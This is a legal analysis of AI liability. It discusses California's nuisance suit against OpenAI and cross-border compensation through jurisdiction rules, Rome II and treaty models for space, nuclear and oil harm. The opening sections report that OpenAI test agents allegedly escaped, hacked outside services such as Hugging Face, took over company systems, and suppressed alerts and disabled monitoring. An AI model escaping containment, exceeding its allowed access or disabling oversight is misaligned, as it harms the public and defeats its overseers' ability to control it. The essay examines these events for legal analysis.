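California's nuisance claim is difficult because the agents have done little harm to the public so far. Courts can stop a nuisance before it hurts anyone, but they generally want proof that the harm is likely. Given OpenAI's record, another escape is very likely, but a disaster is much less likely. If one escape in 1,000 caused widespread harm, there would be about an 8% chance that 80 more escapes would cause such harm.

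The state's best precedent is the law on explosives. The Second Restatement gives storing explosives in the middle of a city as an example of a public nuisance, although most such stores never blow up. A small chance of many deaths can therefore be enough to make an activity a public nuisance. OpenAI would reply that the effects of dynamite are well known, but nobody can say whether the chance of its agents killing many people is one in 1,000 or one in a million.

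OpenAI could also argue that no court order is needed because it has already fixed the problem. It says it has built more isolated test environments, tightened restrictions on internet access and added monitoring. It also paused training of its most capable models from September 25 until October 1. Bonta can respond that in early October the company reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, which makes OpenAI's argument hard to sustain.

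### Whether internal testing interferes with a public right

OpenAI could argue that its tests were private and that its agents broke into private computers. The Second Restatement distinguishes public rights from each person's right not to be assaulted, defrauded or carelessly injured. On that view, Hugging Face and the other victims each have their own claim, and adding these claims together does not create a public nuisance.

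Running the tests internally is no defence if their effects reach the public, just as a factory is not excused because it produces its smoke indoors. The number of victims matters more. The lead paint ruling helps California on this point, because the court found interference with a public right even though the harm occurred in individual homes. The state's argument is strongest for attacks on services many people share, such as public websites and code repositories. The agents' takeover of OpenAI's own systems is poor evidence of a public nuisance in itself, but it suggests that the company could not contain them.

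OpenAI would also ask the court to consider the value of the tests. Before releasing a model, a developer has to find out whether it can hack, and a ban on testing could leave the public in more danger. This is a good argument against a ban, but not against better isolation. If a secure test costs slightly more than an insecure one and the developer learns just as much from it, running the insecure one has no social value.

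### Who controlled the cause

Control is the strongest part of California's case. Johnson & Johnson no longer controlled its pills once it had sold them, and gun makers could blame criminals who misused their products. But OpenAI chose the tests, ran the agents on computers it had selected, and could have shut them down, and no customer or criminal was involved.

Claiming to have lost control of the agents would not help OpenAI, because the test under California law is whether the defendant created or helped to create the hazard. Letting dangerous agents escape is a way of creating one. California also has evidence that OpenAI knew of the danger, since the company, according to the complaint, has been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade.

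The theory would be much weaker against a developer whose open-weight model helped a stranger make a virus. Oklahoma's objection about control would apply in full. Even under California's lead paint ruling, the state would have to show that the developer knowingly promoted a dangerous use, and advertising a model as good at biology does not amount to promoting it for weapons.

### Regulation by lawsuit

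Critics say that suits like these ask judges to do a legislature's job. Hyperdimensional's *For All Issues So Triable* objects that the court order the Raine family wants, which includes mandatory age checks for ChatGPT, "amounts to public policy". The plaintiff in the Hawaii case nearly agrees with the critics, writing in Scientific American's *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT* that he was not comfortable leaving such decisions to a president and Congress that had done nothing to regulate AI.

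OpenAI can also argue that California has already regulated frontier developers. The legislature passed SB 53 in 2025 without SB 1047's general duty to prevent critical harm, which suggests that it preferred disclosure for the time being. But under California's civil code, a statute protects an activity from being a nuisance only if it expressly authorises it, and SB 53 does not authorise developers to test hacking agents in an insecure environment.

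The objection is most convincing when a state asks a court to settle an open scientific question. A judge has no good way to decide whether a self-improving model is aligned with human values, which some of the October suits might require. California's case could end in a much more modest order requiring OpenAI to keep test agents off the internet, monitor them continuously and report every escape to the state. OpenAI has already promised to do much of this.

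Judges might still struggle to keep such an order up to date. OpenAI published research in November finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable, so monitoring that satisfied the court one year could be inadequate the next.

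## Harm that crosses borders

Some of the alleged victims in California's case against OpenAI are foreign governments. A frontier model can easily do harm in a country where its developer has no staff and little money, and victims there face obstacles that American claimants don't.

Suppose a company trains a model in California. A gang in Brazil uses it to write ransomware, which shuts down 60 hospitals in Germany for ten days. Forty patients die. The police never catch the gang, so the families seek compensation from the developer because its safeguards were inadequate.

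### Where the families can sue

The families could sue at home. EU rules on jurisdiction mostly cover defendants based in the EU and let each country apply its own rules to everyone else. Germany allows people to sue where a tort harmed them, even if the defendant acted abroad.

If an Irish subsidiary ran the developer's European service, the victims could sue the subsidiary under the EU rules, either where the event causing the damage took place or where the damage occurred. *Jurisdiction in tort claims for non-physical harm under Brussels 2012, Article 7(2)* explains that victims can't sue in a country merely because they suffered financial loss there after the initial damage occurred elsewhere. A French company that owned one of the hospitals could not sue in Paris just because its profits fell.

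The families could also sue in California, where the developer has most of its money. But under a doctrine called forum non conveniens, American judges can dismiss a case that a foreign court could hear more conveniently. OpenAI has made a similar argument in the Tumbler Ridge cases.

The best-known example is the litigation over the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India, which killed thousands of people living near a pesticide plant. The victims sued the plant's American parent, Union Carbide, in the United States. In *In Re Union Carbide Corp. Gas Plant Disaster* (1986), a federal court in New York held that foreigners' choice of an American court "deserves less deference" than a citizen's, and sent the case to India on certain conditions. The appeal court upheld the condition that Union Carbide accept the Indian courts' jurisdiction, but struck out the condition that it agree to let the victims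 enforce an Indian judgment in the United States (Environmental Law Reporter, 1987).

India's Supreme Court approved a settlement of $470 million, an average of less than $1,000 for each of the more than half a million people eventually compensated. Victims who called the settlement inadequate sued again in Texas, and an American court again dismissed their claims, according to Quimbee's *Bi v. Union Carbide*.

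The German families would have a better argument for keeping their case in California because the developer's engineers and test results would be there, whereas the plant, its staff and its records were in India.

### Whose law applies

A German court would choose the law under the European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 864/2007* (2007), usually called Rome II. Its general rule applies the law of the country where the damage occurs, wherever the defendant acted. The patients died in Germany, so German law would govern a negligence claim. For a product liability claim, the court would first look to the law of the country where the victim lived, if the developer marketed the product there. A developer that had kept its model out of Europe might be able to rely on Californian law instead.

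The court would still consider the safety rules that applied where the developer acted, so obeying California's SB 53 could help the developer's defence. If Californian law did apply and allowed the kind of near-miss award Weil proposes, a German judge could refuse it, because Rome II lets courts reject excessive punitive damages.

If the ransomware also hit hospitals in eleven other countries, a single court might have to apply the laws of twelve countries. The European Commission's *Report on the application of Regulation (EC) No 864/2007* (2025) accepts that a group action can require this, because courts locate the damage separately for each victim. It says the Commission will study this further but concludes that it may be too early for special rules on AI.

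Rome II already lets victims of environmental damage choose the law of the country where the polluter acted. The EU could now extend that choice to victims of AI harm. If California made developers strictly liable and Germany didn't, the choice would considerably help the families of victims in Germany.

### Collecting the money

If a German court ordered the developer to pay €200 million, the families could seize the developer's own bank accounts anywhere in the EU, though a subsidiary's money would be harder to reach. They would need an American court to enforce the rest of the judgment.

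No treaty requires an American court to enforce a foreign judgment for the families. The United States signed the Hague Judgments Convention in 2022 but has not ratified it, and China is not listed as a signatory or party in the Dutch government's treaty database (Verdragenbank, *Convention on the recognition and enforcement of foreign judgments*). Even ratification might not help the families. Under HCCH's *Convention on the Recognition and Enforcement of Foreign Judgments* (2019), a judgment over a death qualifies for enforcement if the act that directly caused the death took place in the country that gave the judgment. The developer would argue that the relevant acts were training and releasing the model, which it did in California.

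The families would therefore rely on Californian law, which is fairly generous. California's *Code of Civil Procedure section 1716* requires courts to recognise a foreign judgment unless they have a specific reason to refuse, such as fraud, an unfair procedure or a conflict with public policy.

The developer's best objection would be that the German court had no jurisdiction over it by Californian standards. Under *Code of Civil Procedure section 1717*, that objection fails if the developer voluntarily took part in the German case for any reason other than to contest jurisdiction or protect seized property. Having a German office would defeat the objection only if the claim arose from business done through that office, and the gang bought its subscription in Brazil. But the section also lets courts recognize grounds for jurisdiction that it doesn't list, and a developer with millions of German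 customers would have trouble persuading a judge that it had too little connection with Germany.

A company can also get a case sent to a foreign court and then attack that court's judgment. Texaco persuaded American courts to send a pollution case to Ecuador, where judges eventually ordered Chevron, its new owner, to pay $9.5 billion. In 2014 a federal judge in New York blocked enforcement in the United States because he found that the claimants' lawyer had won the judgment through fraud and bribery. Moss (2019) explains in *Bridging the Gap* that judges compare the courts that could hear a case when deciding whether to dismiss it, but look at how the completed case was conducted when deciding whether to enforce a judgment.

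### When one state can claim against another

Germany could also make a claim against the United States on behalf of its citizens. The claim would start from the no-harm rule, under which a state must not let people use its territory to cause serious harm in another state.

The rule comes from a dispute over a privately owned smelter in Trail, British Columbia, whose sulphur dioxide damaged crops and trees in Washington State. Canada agreed to pay $350,000 for damage before 1932, and an arbitration tribunal awarded another $78,000 in 1938 for later damage. In 1941 the tribunal held Canada responsible for the smelter's conduct and ordered limits on its emissions. Under the tribunal's rule, the harm had to be serious and proven by clear and convincing evidence.

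Canada had already agreed to the arbitration and to the first payment, so the case is weak authority for making states pay for everything their companies do. Under the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, a private company's conduct generally counts as the state's only if the state directed or controlled it, or adopted it as its own. The United States did not train the model or tell the gang to use it.

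Germany would have to show that the United States had itself failed to exercise due diligence, meaning the care a government should take to prevent harm from its territory. International courts have held that riskier activities require more care and that the standard can rise as scientists learn more. Germany could point out that the US government knew of the incidents in 2026 and still required no licence to train or release a frontier model. The United States would reply that several US states regulate developers and that no government can prevent every crime.

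It is also uncertain whether this duty applies to software. Most of the decisions concern pollution, and the British government said in 2021 that states had not yet established a binding rule of due diligence specific to cyberspace. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues from human rights law instead that a state's duty to protect life covers threats to people abroad from AI developed on its territory. It relies on a statement about climate change by the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, whose jurisdiction the United States has never accepted. Germany would have trouble finding any court to hear its claim, since the United States withdrew its general consent to the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice in the 1980s.

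### The 2006 principles

The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, tried to help victims without proving that a state had done wrong. Its 2006 principles on allocating loss ask each state to ensure prompt and adequate compensation for cross-border damage from hazardous activities on its territory. The state should:

- make the operator or another suitable party liable without proof of fault
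- require that party to have insurance or other financial security
- set up industry funds where appropriate
- find more money if these sources fall short
- give foreign victims the same access to its courts as its own citizens

Under these principles, the United States would hold the developer strictly liable and require it to carry insurance, and the German families could claim compensation in California on the same terms as Americans. But the principles aren't binding, and the Commission wrote them with physical hazards such as chemicals in mind. It also defined the operator as whoever controls the activity when the accident happens. That could be the developer if the model ran on its servers, but it would be the gang if the gang had downloaded the weights.

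### Satellites, reactors and oil tankers

The 1972 Space Liability Convention goes much further, because it makes states pay for damage caused by private launches. The launching state is absolutely liable for damage on Earth, as Taylor Wessing's *AI in orbit* notes, but liable only for fault if the damage occurs in space. A launching state is any state that launches an object or procures its launch, or whose territory or facility is used (*Outer Space Liability for Damages*). If there are several, a victim state can claim the full amount from any of them.

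The convention's main test came in January 1978, when Cosmos 954, a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor, broke up over northern Canada and scattered radioactive debris. The search and cleanup cost about 14 million Canadian dollars. Canada claimed just over 6 million, and in 1981 the Soviet Union agreed to pay 3 million without admitting liability. The payment covered about a fifth of Canada's costs, even though the satellite's ownership was undisputed.

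Applied to AI, this model would make the United States pay Germany even if the developer had been careful or was bankrupt. The US government would then have a strong reason to require developers to carry insurance, as it already does for companies that launch rockets.

Under the nuclear conventions, the operator pays first and states pay second. The conventions also make cross-border claims easier, because one country's courts normally hear all the cases and the other members enforce those courts' judgments. A separate treaty, the Convention on Supplementary Compensation, has a shared fund to which countries contribute mainly according to their reactor capacity. The treaty reserves half the fund for victims outside the country where the accident happened. A similar fund for AI could base contributions on computing capacity. If the United States had 75% of the members' total capacity, it would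 owe $7.5 billion of a $10 billion payment.

The third system covers oil spills from tankers. A tanker's owner is strictly liable up to a limit and must carry insurance. Above that limit, an international fund pays, financed by companies that receive large amounts of oil by sea. The fund and the owner's insurance together provide a little under $300 million per spill, and a supplementary fund raises the total to about $1 billion in countries that have joined it. After the tanker *Prestige* sank off Spain in 2002, Spanish courts put the damage at more than €1.5 billion, but the combined limit then was about €172 million.

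| System | Who pays | Most money available | An AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space | Launching state | No limit | State where the developer trained or released the model |
| Nuclear (Paris system) | Operator, then states | €1.5 billion as a minimum guarantee | Developer, then states |
| Oil | Shipowner, then oil receivers | About $1 billion | Developer, then companies that sell or use AI |

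### Why states rarely ratify liability treaties

Several similar treaties have received few or no ratifications. Nine countries signed the Council of Europe's 1993 convention on damage from dangerous activities, and none ratified it. A 2003 protocol on industrial accidents that pollute shared rivers has 24 signatures and one ratification.

Countries with a large industry would mostly pay rather than receive money under such treaties, and countries without one often see no urgent need to join. Members may also have to rewrite their tort law. Even a widely supported system can fail to cover a major accident. The Soviet Union belonged to neither the Paris nor the Vienna nuclear convention when the Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986, and it paid other countries nothing. Tran notes that the two systems also operated separately until the late 1980s, so victims in one group's territory were not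 automatically entitled to compensation for an accident in the other's.

The oil treaties succeeded partly because a huge spill off Britain in 1967 had frightened coastal states, and partly because ports can turn away an uninsured tanker whatever flag it flies. The EU could similarly close its market to frontier developers without adequate insurance. It would not need American or Chinese consent, but a gang in Brazil could still use an uninsured model.

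### Proposals for AI

Proposals for AI are much less detailed than these treaties. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* favours layering strict liability, compensation funds, channelling and risk-sharing between countries, but Tran deliberately offers no specific design. One of its more useful models is the no-fault programme for people injured by COVID-19 vaccines in poorer countries. Victims could claim without proving anyone's carelessness, even where courts barely functioned. That would matter if the gang had attacked hospitals in Malawi instead of Germany.

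Tran objects that vaccines were a public good, whereas private companies develop AI largely for profit, so public money would cover their losses while they kept the gains. This is a good argument for a levy on the industry, but a weaker one for keeping governments out altogether, since patients in a closed hospital need help as urgently as people in a pandemic.

Other proposals focus on preventing harm. ICT4Peace (2026) proposes a narrow binding treaty on loss of control and on biological, cyber and military misuse, covering only systems above a threshold of computing power and capability. Such a treaty could also contain liability rules. The Council of Europe's AI convention, the first binding treaty on AI, requires remedies for human rights violations, but GPPi's *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2026) expects the convention's exemptions for private companies and national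 security to weaken it. Oweke, in *Who Is Accountable When AI Goes Global?*, suggests that the United Nations could broker agreements on cross-border harm, because countries' different approaches make shared rules on attribution and responsibility harder to apply.

### Unknown models, outsiders and armies

Any of these systems would be hard to apply if investigators couldn't tell which model the gang had used. The space model would fail completely, because Germany would not know which state to bill. An oil-style fund would do better. The existing oil fund pays even if nobody can identify the tanker, as long as the victim proves that the oil came from one. An AI fund could likewise pay once the hospitals proved that some frontier model had made the attack possible. Even that might be hard to prove, and if the fund relaxed the requirement too far, it would become a general insurer against hacking.

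A levy would also work fairly well if some states didn't join. The oil fund covers damage in member countries whatever the ship's nationality, and it charges the companies that receive the oil. If European countries charged companies for the AI they bought, purchases of Chinese models would help finance the AI fund even if China never joined.

Open-weight models are harder to tax because a free download involves no sale. A levy on AI chips or rented computing power would cover some of their use. The space convention is stricter, since a launching state stays liable even if its satellite falls decades later. A similar rule for AI models would make a government liable for harm caused by any copy of weights published from its territory, for as long as anyone used them. Few governments would accept such a rule, but it would give them a strong reason to check the most dangerous models before release.

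Private claims are least useful against a foreign military. Rome II does not cover acts of state authority, the Hague convention excludes the activities of armed forces, and states usually have immunity in other countries' courts. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) points out that attribution in law is simple, because a state is responsible for what its own organs do even if an AI system carries out the individual action. Proving who carried out an attack and obtaining compensation are much harder. The American and British governments blamed Russia's military for NotPetya, malware that caused an estimated $10 billion of damage in 2017, but Russia denied responsibility and has paid nothing.

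The space convention has no exception for military satellites, and Cosmos 954 was a naval surveillance satellite. The oil fund doesn't pay for spills caused by war or by warships. Tran reads the Paris Convention as making no exception for war, but Article 9 of the convention excuses the operator when armed conflict directly causes the accident. An AI fund would probably need a similar exception to attract members. The fund should at least have to prove that the exception applies, as the oil fund does, so that the families wouldn't lose their compensation just because nobody could prove whether the gang was working for a government.
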